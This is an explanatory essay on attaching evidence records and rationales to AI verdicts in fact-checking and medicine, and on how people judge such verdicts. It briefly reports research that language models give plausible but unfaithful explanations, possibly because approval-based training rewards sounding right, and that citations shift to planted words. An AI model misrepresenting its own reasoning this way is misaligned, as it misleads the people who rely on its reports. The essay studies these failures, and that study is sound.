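# Evidence and explanations alongside AI verdicts on factuality and safety

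## Verdict, explanation and evidence record

AI systems produce verdicts on what people read and use, and often on the output of other AI systems. A fact-checking tool labels a claim true or false. A moderation filter labels a message safe or unsafe. A company announces that its newest AI model is safe to release. The process that produces a verdict is an assessment. People who have to act on a verdict, such as doctors, editors or regulators, may get it alone, with an explanation, or with the evidence behind it. Researchers on explainable AI and human-computer interaction have spent years testing how these additions affect the people who receive them. Their results are hard to compare without a shared vocabulary, partly because the word "explanation" is used for quite different things.

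### One verdict on three displays

In an invented case, a hospital pharmacist asks an AI assistant for the highest daily dose of a painkiller for a patient whose kidneys work poorly. The assistant answers 200 mg. A second program, the checker, compares this answer with a library of drug documents and labels it "supported". The checker is an AI judge, a language model that assesses the output or behaviour of another model.

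On the barest display the pharmacist sees the answer and the word "supported". Another display adds a rationale, which is an explanation in free text by the checker itself or by another model: "The prescribing information limits the daily dose to 200 mg in patients with reduced kidney function, so the answer agrees with official guidance." A third display shows an evidence record instead. This is a stored list of the claims behind the verdict, each tied to a source passage, data value or logged event that a reader can check. The dose answer contains one claim, so its record has one entry:

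| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The maximum daily dose in reduced kidney function is 200 mg |
| Source | Manufacturer's prescribing information |
| Location | Section 4.2, second paragraph |
| Passage | "In moderate renal impairment, do not exceed 200 mg daily." |
| Relation to the claim | Supports |
| Date | Document revised March 2024, checked 2 December 2026 |
| Checker version | 3.1 |

Now suppose that the patient's impairment is severe, and that the next paragraph of the same document sets a limit of 100 mg. The verdict is wrong because the passage covers only moderate impairment. The word "moderate" was lost when "moderate renal impairment" was paraphrased as "reduced kidney function" in the rationale. A pharmacist who reads the record can spot the mismatch, then use the location field to find the passage and read the correct limit in the paragraph after it.

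The other fields matter at other moments. The date tells her whether a newer revision might have changed the limit. If the hospital later finds a fault in version 3.1 of the checker, the last field lets it trace the other verdicts which that version produced. Source, location, date and version together give the provenance of the evidence: where it came from and how it reached the verdict. The entry "supports" is different, because it is the checker's own small verdict and can be as wrong as the label on top. What makes it checkable is the passage beside it. (Real systems store varying subsets of these fields.)

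### Is it right, and why?

An assessment tries to settle whether the answer is right. An explanation answers a why-question, and "why" has two senses, which the philosopher of science Carl Hempel distinguished in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). Someone who asks why the planets move in elliptical orbits accepts that they do and wants to know the cause. But someone told that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic may ask why without accepting the forecast, because they want grounds for believing it.

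A pharmacist can ask both questions about the dose. Why the checker printed "supported" is a question about how a program works, while why one should believe that 200 mg is the limit is a question about the drug. Hempel also held that a good answer to the first sort of question gives grounds for believing the thing explained. Here, the thing explained is the checker's output. A complete account of the checker's workings therefore gives excellent grounds for believing that it printed "supported", which the pharmacist already knows, but may give none for believing that 200 mg is the limit.

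Official definitions tend to cover both senses. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. It distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. A system can correctly describe how it reached a wrong decision, or misdescribe how it reached a right one.

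A verdict and the reasons given for it can therefore differ in quality in several ways. In the severe-impairment case, the verdict is wrong but the reasons are persuasive. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) gives a similar made-up example from content moderation. A model decides to remove a comment and explains that the comment contains a certain swear word, which is a personal attack. The explanation seems to apply the rules correctly, but the comment used the word to praise the barbecue at a new restaurant. A reader can discover this only if the display quotes the sentence.

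A correct verdict can also rest on bad reasons. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small language model five passages per question and told it to cite one for every sentence of its answer. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into another passage, the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and asked again. The answer stayed correct, but the model now cited the plot summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still there. Citations followed the planted words for between 9% and 15% of the tested claims on three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set drawn from the web. The test measures how easily matching words can move a citation, so it is at best an indirect measure of how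 often citations are bad when no words have been planted.

A verdict can also be right but come with no reasons. If the patient's impairment is moderate, 200 mg is correct, and so is the bare label "supported". But the pharmacist sees the same screen as in the severe case, so she can either trust the label or look the dose up herself. People disagree about whether thorough testing of the checker would justify trusting it.

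### Faithful, plausible, supported

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the verdict. It is plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In language processing research, the standard statement of this distinction is in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since the judge would be giving legal weight to reasoning that never took place. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that language models tend to produce explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. One reason, the paper conjectures, is that training models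 on human approval may reward explanations that sound right.

Support is a third property. A source supports a claim when it gives good reason to accept the claim, however the checker reached its verdict. Suppose the checker had learned that statements about doses in manufacturers' documents are nearly always right, and printed "supported" as soon as it found the manufacturer's name. A faithful explanation would report that. Few pharmacists would find it convincing, and the name gives no reason to choose 200 mg over 100 mg. *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (2020) makes the general point that a feature of a text can predict a label without bearing directly on it.

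A citation can also support an answer that the model did not take from the cited document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) illustrates this with the question of Germany's capital. A model that learned the answer in training can write "Berlin" and then look for a document to cite. If it picks one that states Berlin is the capital, the citation supports the answer but misreports where the answer came from. If it picks one about Berlin's nightlife because the name occurs in it, the citation also fails to support the answer. A reader cannot tell the first citation from a faithful one, where the model did take the answer from the document, because the text on the screen is identical.

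Wallat and colleagues think it matters to the reader how a checker came to choose its evidence, above all in law and medicine, where documents are complex and checking support takes skill. Elbakian and Carton care less about this. They argue that for someone who wants to catch errors, it is more useful to ask what the quality of the evidence reveals about the verdict. The disagreement seems to depend on whether the reader can judge the passage. A pharmacist can read a sentence on renal dosing and decide for herself, however the checker chose it, but a patient may be unable to and then has to rely on the checker's process.

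Poor evidence can warn a capable reader that a verdict is wrong, but how useful that warning is varies by task. Elbakian and Carton had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 quote evidence for their labels, and scored the quotations from 0 to 1 by their overlap with passages that human annotators had chosen. On scientific claims, GPT-4's evidence scored 0.76 when its label was right and 0.11 when it was wrong, mostly because the wrong labels came with passages the annotators had not picked. On health questions, the scores were 0.37 and 0.29, a gap too small to be statistically reliable, so poor evidence would have given little warning of a wrong label.

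*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that many papers call an output "faithful" when it agrees with the text the model received. That meaning is much closer to "support". Keeping the two words separate prevents confusion, because an explanation can agree with every available document and still misreport how the checker reached its label.

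None of these properties guarantees that an explanation helps anyone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility, or whether an explanation helps users reach their goal, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when its output is wrong. The highlights never reflect the model's reasoning, but users would still do better with them, because they would accept the outputs with sensible-looking highlights.

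### One output or a whole model

The dose verdict concerns a single output, but developers also issue verdicts on whole models, such as that a model is "below the risk threshold" for some kind of harm. They usually publish these in a model report (also called a system card or model card), the developer's own account of a model's tests and safety. These verdicts rest on a different kind of evidence: test questions and scores, human reviewers' judgements, and traces. A trace is the log of what an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser) did and what its tools returned.

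Suppose the developer of the dose assistant tests it on 1,000 questions, finds 970 answers correct and declares it safe for hospital pharmacies. An evidence record for that verdict would link the 97% figure to the question set, the individual scores, the date and the model version. The pharmacist could not use that record to determine whether the assistant's answer for today's patient is correct. A correct answer today is also little evidence of how reliable the assistant is overall. If most of the 30 errors concern severe kidney impairment, the assistant's error rate on a kidney ward will be much higher than the 3% in the model report.

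Developers often have an AI judge score thousands of single outputs and add up the results, so the judge's mistakes carry over into the verdict on the model. But verdicts on single outputs and verdicts on models have different readers, with different needs. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should value explanations by the decisions they make possible. It lists a plain-language rationale as the right output for an end user deciding whether to override a system, and summaries of the whole system for auditors and policymakers.

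### Measuring whether people judge better

If the point of showing evidence is better judgement, the measure has to be what people do. Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Underreliance is rejecting an output that is right, and its rate is the share of right outputs that people reject. Discrimination combines them:

discrimination = share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

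This equals 100% minus both error rates. It is 100 points for someone who accepts every right output and no wrong ones, and zero for someone who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often.

Imagine that pharmacists review 100 dose answers, all labelled "supported", of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. The figures below are invented.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Underreliance | Overreliance | Discrimination | Correct decisions |
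|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 10% | 70% | 20 points | 78 |
| Rationale | 76 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 5% | 85% | 10 points | 79 |
| Evidence record | 68 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 15% | 25% | 60 points | 83 |

The rationale halves discrimination but still raises the number of correct decisions by one, because it makes people accept more answers and most answers are right. Somebody who accepted all 100 without reading them would make 80 correct decisions. The evidence record has a drawback too, as the pharmacists now reject 12 sound answers instead of 8. Discrimination gives both kinds of error the same weight, which a hospital would not, so the two rates need to be reported alongside it.

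For real figures, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, which makes underreliance 26.6%, overreliance 35.7% and discrimination about 38 points. (Choosing more research counts as rejection here, though some of it was surely caution.)

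The same experiment shows why usefulness ratings are a poor substitute for measuring people's decisions. All participants could open the source documents. Some also saw a rationale for the verdict, others saw a rationale for the system's uncertainty, and the rest saw only the verdict and a certainty score. People with the verdict rationale rated the explanation 5.12 out of 7 for usefulness, against 4.70 in the group without one, a statistically reliable difference. Their discrimination was effectively the same, at 36.6 points against 37.3. People gave higher ratings when the system was right than when it was wrong, but the ratings did not show which display led to better decisions.

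Trust ratings have a similar defect because they measure an attitude, while *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is an act. People short of time may rely on a system they distrust. Higher trust can also make people more likely to accept both right and wrong outputs, as the rationale in the table did. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust and confidence ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

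Rates from different experiments may not be comparable even when they share a name. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could revise. Raees and Papangelis explain that this design is attractive because someone who accepts the AI's answer may already have agreed with it, so only a change of mind shows influence. The design also changes what researchers count. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports overreliance of 1.7%, measured as the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the AI's advice, so this figure is not comparable with Warren and colleagues' 35.7%.

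All these rates assume that an output is right or wrong as a whole and that the user either accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues object that much chatbot use doesn't fit these assumptions. An answer may give the correct dose but the wrong interval between doses, and the pharmacist may keep one and change the other, or ask more questions first. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the output remains in the user's final text and whether the user checked anything. Where an evidence record splits the answer into claims, researchers could also measure acceptance of each claim.

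## Why a tested verdict may still need evidence, and the case that testing is enough

Testing can show how often a checker is right. People disagree about whether that is enough for someone who has to act on a particular verdict. They have argued most about medicine, where doctors have long used effective treatments before anyone could explain why they worked.

### What a test result leaves open

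Suppose a newspaper runs 1,000 claims through a checker, and 100 of them are false. The checker flags 90 of the false claims and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 true claims, or 5%. It misjudges 55 claims in total, so its overall accuracy is 94.5%. But 45 of its 135 flags are wrong, so an editor looking at any one flag faces a one-in-three chance that it is wrong.

The two figures differ so much because true claims outnumber false ones nine to one, and even a small error rate on that many true claims produces many wrong flags. A more detailed test report could include the error rate for flags alone, or break it down by subject. But any such figure, like the 97% for the dose assistant, is a rate for a group, so the editor can't use it to tell which flags are wrong.

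The person whose claim the checker flagged, say a freelance reporter who stands to lose a commission, has a different problem. Against a bare label she can only insist that she is right, and the 94.5% counts against her. If an evidence record shows that the checker compared her sentence about the 2024 budget with a table from 2023, she can contest the verdict on that ground. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) raises the same problem for patients. If a black box, meaning a system whose workings people cannot follow, recommends a course of chemotherapy, patient and doctor have little means of finding out whether the advice assumes, for example, that a longer life is worth more pain. An explanation may not solve this problem. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) argues that current concepts of explainability cannot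 accommodate patients' interests.

Whoever maintains the checker needs to know what caused its errors. If 30 of the 45 wrong flags came from the outdated budget table, replacing that file would remove two thirds of them. The maintainer can't learn this from the test score, which would be the same if each wrong flag had a different cause.

### When reading the evidence pays

Now give the editor an evidence record with each flag, and assume that readers of the records overturn 80% of the wrong flags and 5% of the right ones. They correct 36 errors and lose 4.5 right flags on average, a net gain of 31.5. About one in ten of the remaining flags is wrong, instead of one in three. In general:

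net gain = (wrong flags × share of them overturned) − (right flags × share of them overturned)

Here there are twice as many right flags as wrong ones, so the evidence helps only if readers overturn wrong flags at more than twice the rate at which they overturn right ones. Different assumptions give quite different results:

| Case | Wrong flags | Right flags | Wrong flags corrected | Right flags lost | Net gain |
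|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 45 | 90 | 36 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| Readers overturn 30% of wrong flags and 20% of right ones | 45 | 90 | 13.5 | 18 | −4.5 |
| Readers reject verdicts at the rates Warren and colleagues found | 45 | 90 | 28.9 | 23.9 | 5.0 |
| Half of the 1,000 claims are false | 25 | 450 | 20 | 22.5 | −2.5 |
| Checker wrongly flags only 0.5% of true claims | 4.5 | 90 | 3.6 | 4.5 | −0.9 |

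The third row uses rates from that experiment, in which people rejected 64.3% of wrong verdicts and 26.6% of right ones. These rates are only a rough guide, because half of the verdicts there were wrong, and people may reject fewer when errors are rarer. In the last two rows, the readers are as good as in the first, but about 95% of the flags are right, so a few needless rejections outweigh the corrections. Real readers would probably adjust to a checker that is nearly always right, though perhaps by no longer reading the records.

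The table weights both kinds of mistake equally. If publishing a false claim does ten times the harm of holding back a true one, losing the 4.5 flags in the first row does as much harm as adding 45 wrong ones. That outweighs the 36 corrections, so the evidence does more harm than good.

Reading the records also takes time. At three minutes each, the records for the 135 flags take 6.75 hours to read, or about 13 minutes for each net error removed. At 20 minutes each, which is plausible for court judgments or trial reports, they take 45 hours. But without records, an editor would have to research each flag from scratch, so a record that replaces a 20-minute search with three minutes of reading is useful even if it doesn't improve anyone's judgement. Reading the records of the 865 claims that passed makes much less sense. At three minutes each, it would take another 43 hours and, at the original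 rates, would catch 8 of the 10 missed falsehoods but turn about 43 correct passes into errors.

*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Vector Institute in Toronto, argues strongly for explanations. But it accepts that radiologists reading stroke patients' scans may have to make do with brief ones, because full explanations would delay treatment.

### The case for testing

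Ramachandram and colleagues also imagine a diagnostic tool that errs in 2% of cases and explains nothing, and a doctor who errs in 15% and can explain every decision. They expect most people would hesitate to trust the tool. But over 1,000 patients, the doctor would make 150 wrong diagnoses and the tool 20. People who put testing first see that difference as a reason not to insist on explanations.

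People who think testing is enough also cite the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium for half a century without knowing how it works. Some persuasive explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because the accepted theory of cancer implied that this would make recurrence less likely, until a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use, although researchers usually have a theory of why they should work. If theories predict results so poorly in medicine, a hospital that demands explanations from AI may end up with a less accurate system whose explanations are more convincing.

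In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor is justified in believing a black box's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. One can assess its reliability by comparing its output with known solutions and experimental data, checking that the results are not artefacts of how the developers built the model, looking at its history of successes and failures, and asking experts. The doctor does not need to know how the program arrived at a particular dose.

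They also doubt that explanations solve the problem of opacity. Engineers often explain a black box by building a second program, which might give the size, shape and colour of a mole as the reasons for a cancer diagnosis. But the doctor then needs a reason to believe that the second program describes the first one correctly, and if the second program is also opaque, she faces the same problem again.

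Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar position from the failures of existing explanation methods. They argue that these methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, on the developers' own data and elsewhere, and warn against requiring explainability. One popular method is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Harvard Medical School (2022), in *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, describes a study of seven heat-map methods on X-rays, covering ten conditions, in which the maps did worse than human experts. A more recent review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still describes after-the-fact explanations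 as unstable and without enough clinical validation.

### Replies to the case for testing

Durán and Jongsma themselves hold that a good test record justifies belief in an algorithm's warning, but that the choice of treatment needs further deliberation. Suppose a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Two doctors may both believe the warning and put safety first, yet one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

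Véliz and colleagues reply that belief and values are hard to separate in medicine, because a diagnosis may already contain a judgement about what counts as a healthy body. They also point out that Durán and Jongsma present reliabilism as an approach that does without transparency, yet write elsewhere in the original paper that transparency is necessary for establishing reliability.

Véliz and colleagues' most practical objection is that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. They imagine a cancer algorithm that correctly treats doubtful scans as serious when the patient lives near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later, the algorithm may start to overdiagnose. Doctors may not notice, because it is hard to tell afterwards that an operation was unnecessary. Aspirin, by contrast, keeps working. An evidence record that listed the patient's address among the reasons could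 prompt a local doctor to object. But Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials would expose the overtreatment, so their example also supports more testing.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin shares the distrust of after-the-fact explanations but proposes a different remedy. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends replacing black boxes with models that are simple enough to read, which she thinks are often just as accurate. Durán and Jongsma object that building only interpretable systems might defeat the purpose of having AI. Rudin's advice seems better suited to risk scores calculated from a table of patient data than to a checker that has to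 read documents, since nobody can write a short list of rules for understanding prescribing information.

A well-known pneumonia case illustrates the disagreement. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that models trained on hospital records rated patients with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. The models did so because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. A doctor who used the score to decide whom to send home could have made a fatal mistake. Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a more transparent model, in which they could see the weight for asthma and correct it.

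A defender of testing can answer that the prediction was accurate for patients who receive the usual care. The mistake would be to use it for a different decision, and a test on that decision would have revealed the problem. That seems correct, but someone has to think of running that test first. In this case, people got the idea from a model they could read.

Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* is more favourable to explanation, arguing that even approximate explanations can improve a user's working understanding of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

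Most of this dispute is about explanations of how a model works, and the objections are weaker when applied to an evidence record. A pharmacist can compare the passage on renal dosing with her patient's case without needing a second program to explain what the first one did.

### Evidence that lets a person verify

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that, in general, an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, they think it matters much less whether the explanation is faithful. Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, a person can either believe it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall.

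Verification can make even an inaccurate AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly on her own and gets suggestions from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The AI's explanations always let her tell whether it is right. She accepts the correct suggestions and classifies the other 90% of the images herself, so her expected accuracy is 10% + (90% × 80%) = 82%.

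To support the thesis, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments and ask whether human and AI together did better than either alone. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five tasks, and the team did better in all five. The team did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did just as well, so the explanations may have added nothing.

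That striking pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves when the results of the experiments were already known. They also treat verifiability as a matter of degree, so it is easy to say that any helpful explanation must have allowed some verification. A harder test would measure how long people take to verify answers with each display, then use those times to predict which displays will improve decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) supports a more modest version of the idea, since one of its key findings is that the effectiveness of AI support depends on the task.

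Evidence often lets a reader verify one answer but not its opposite. If the AI's path crosses a wall, that path is bad, but another may exist. In fact-checking, a passage can verify the label "supported", but "unsupported" may mean only that a search found nothing, and a reader would have to search again to confirm it. For some questions, no explanation allows verification in time. Nobody can check today whether a defendant will reoffend next year, so a tested error rate may be the best guide available.

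Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of overreliance, which counts every acceptance of a wrong output as a fault. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They prefer to ask whether people rely on whichever of the two is more likely to be right. By that standard, a good enough test result can justify accepting a verdict without reading any evidence.

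In mathematics, verification can be complete. In 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, with a research system that ran an Anthropic model. The proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. Someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true only has to trust Lean and be satisfied that the formal statement matches the conjecture. They don't have to follow the argument or trust the model that found it. The certificate can establish that the theorem is true and still leave a mathematician with no idea why. In this case, Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers behind the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

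A drug dose has no certificate of this kind. The prescribing information may be out of date, and deciding whether a passage applies to the patient takes judgement.

### Evidence for and against each option

Fok and Weld describe a second maze, which has three exits, and the task is to find the nearest one. A path to the exit the AI recommends doesn't help much, because another exit might be closer. They conjecture that people would do better if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit.

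Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes something similar for decisions in general, which he calls "evaluative AI". He compares two friends who give advice: Bluster, who announces an answer and defends it, and Prudence, who asks what the other person is considering and then gives evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. He argues that recommendations make people fixate on one option, whereas good decision makers come up with several and look for evidence for and against each.

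Such a display would show the pharmacist 200 mg next to 100 mg. It would list the sentence about moderate impairment as evidence for 200 mg, and the patient's test results, which show severe impairment, as evidence against it. It would list the next paragraph of the document as evidence for 100 mg. She would probably notice the error, but the display works only if the system includes 100 mg among the options and finds the right paragraph.

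Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built and tested a version for guessing house prices. They calculated how strongly each feature of a house counts for or against each price band:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the option is true ÷ probability of the feature if it is false)

Suppose a modern kitchen is four times as likely in a high-priced house as in any other. It then has a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of "high". If it were a quarter as likely, the weight would be −1.4. The weights add up to the total evidence for an option.

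Participants saw six features of a house and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price bands, also without the prediction. The third group made the most accurate decisions. It overrelied less than people who saw the prediction, but underrelied slightly more.

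The result gives Miller some support, though house prices are an easy test case. Adding up the weights assumes that the features are independent, but well-built houses tend to have good kitchens, so the total may count the same quality twice. The display also only partly hides the recommendation. When all options start out equally likely, the model predicts the one with the highest total, so a participant can work out the prediction by adding up the weights.

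Miller recommends his approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore. If it doubled the reading time for the newspaper's 135 flags, the editor would need 13.5 hours instead of 6.75. People may also dislike the extra work, even if they say otherwise at a talk. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running clinical case study, notes that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Miller cites an experiment on designs that push people to think, for example by making them decide before they see the AI's advice. These designs reduced overreliance somewhat, but participants liked them least.

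### Interpretation as a test of the model

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a good enough explanation of a model is itself a test of it. Two models can get the same benchmark score even though one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut that will fail on unfamiliar material. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, could in principle tell the two apart.

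Lee and colleagues set three conditions for a claim about a model's workings. It must be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning researchers find the same mechanism on repeated runs and in different kinds of text. It must also be predictive, meaning it implies something about how the model will behave on untested inputs.

They illustrate the conditions with a program that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose researchers find a unit inside the model that becomes active whenever this happens, and conclude that the program assumes doctors are men. If every man in the training data is a doctor and every doctor is a man, the unit might be responding to either property. If it responds to maleness, it is working correctly, but if it responds to the profession, the program is biased. Researchers can test which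 is right with a sentence about a male nurse, which should activate the unit only if it responds to maleness.

By Lee and colleagues' own scoring, none of four common families of methods meets all three conditions:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many candidate concepts | Maybe | No | Maybe |
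| Concept bottleneck models, which route their predictions through concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show how a model weights parts of its input | No | No | No |
| Probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a property from a model's internal state | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

In one case they cite, researchers used chat conversations to find a feature linked to refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need access to a model's internal parameters, which companies often keep private. A hospital that buys such a model would have to rely on the developer's interpretation.

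Groth, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation as Evaluation*, make a similar-sounding proposal that requires much less of an explanation. They suggest scoring the explanations a system gives for its outputs and using the scores as a proxy for its performance. This would be convenient when nobody has the correct answers yet, for example when a system predicts the result of a clinical trial. But their possible criteria include persuasiveness and clarity as well as soundness. The rationale for the 200 mg dose was clear and persuasive, though the dose was wrong. Someone scoring the rationale for soundness would have found the error only by checking the dose against the prescribing information.

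### Two legal tests

Two laws deal with what people can see when software influences a decision about an individual. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must make its recommendations to health professionals and must not analyse medical images. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software in deciding about a patient. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the review requirement is in the statute and still applies.

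The dose assistant might well meet that condition if it came with an evidence record, but would probably fail if it gave only the word "supported". Software that fails is still legal, but its developer generally has to meet the requirements for medical devices, which can include showing the regulator that the product is safe and effective. The law therefore allows for both sides of the dispute, since a developer can either offer evidence that a doctor can check or submit to the regulator's scrutiny.

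Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention source passages, so a good rationale might satisfy it. Most medical devices fall outside it because the Act classes them as high-risk under a separate list.

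Under the original Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for the systems Article 86 covers. Without those definitions, it is hard to say which decisions give people the right to an explanation.

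## How systems attach checkable evidence to a verdict

The pharmacist's evidence record had only one entry because the answer contained only one claim, but most answers contain several. A program that checks them has to identify the claims, find evidence on each and decide what that evidence establishes. Several recent systems save the result of every step, so readers can check it and researchers can see where wrong verdicts come from.

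### Splitting an answer into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) described a basic version of this process in *FActScore*, a method for scoring long answers. It has four steps:

1. Split the answer into short claims that state one fact each.
2. Search a trusted collection of documents for passages on each claim.
3. Judge whether the passages support the claim.
4. Combine the judgements into a score, which is the share of claims with support.

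An answer that makes ten claims, nine of them with support, scores 90%.

Each step can lose or distort evidence. Suppose the dose assistant writes that in severe kidney impairment the limit is 100 mg a day, split into two doses. The first step might drop the condition and produce the claim "The limit is 100 mg a day", which a passage about different patients could then support or contradict. The last step can hide a serious error, because an answer with one wrong dose and nine correct claims about storage and packaging still scores high. The score also covers only what the answer states, so omitting a vital warning doesn't lower it.

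The search can also fail to give the AI judge the passages it needs. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses the made-up claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The third shares no important word with the claim except "France", so a search for the claim's own words may miss it. Even if the search finds all three, the program usually has to cut the results down to a few passages that the judge can read, and it may drop one of the three.

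### Finding evidence and using it

Pavlíček and colleagues built a fact-checker that saves the passages it finds, the ones it sends to the judge model, the judge's reply and the final verdict. They ran it on 293 claims from three public test sets. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 contain claims about facts in Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. Human annotators had already labelled each claim and marked the evidence for the label. The judge was a freely available model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

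In the first experiment, the fact-checker searched small collections that held only the annotators' evidence, so almost any search would find it. A single search returned the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The fact-checker still failed on 78 of the 293 claims, and in 56 of those cases the judge had the complete evidence. More elaborate versions could search again, but there was almost no evidence left to find, and they made two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain.

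In the second experiment, the fact-checker searched all of Wikipedia for the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims, and thousands of archived web pages for the AVeriTeC claims. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. Poor retrieval probably explains part of the AVeriTeC result. Of the 99 claims whose annotations cited web pages, only 39 had all the cited pages in their collection, and the judge received all the cited pages for only six.

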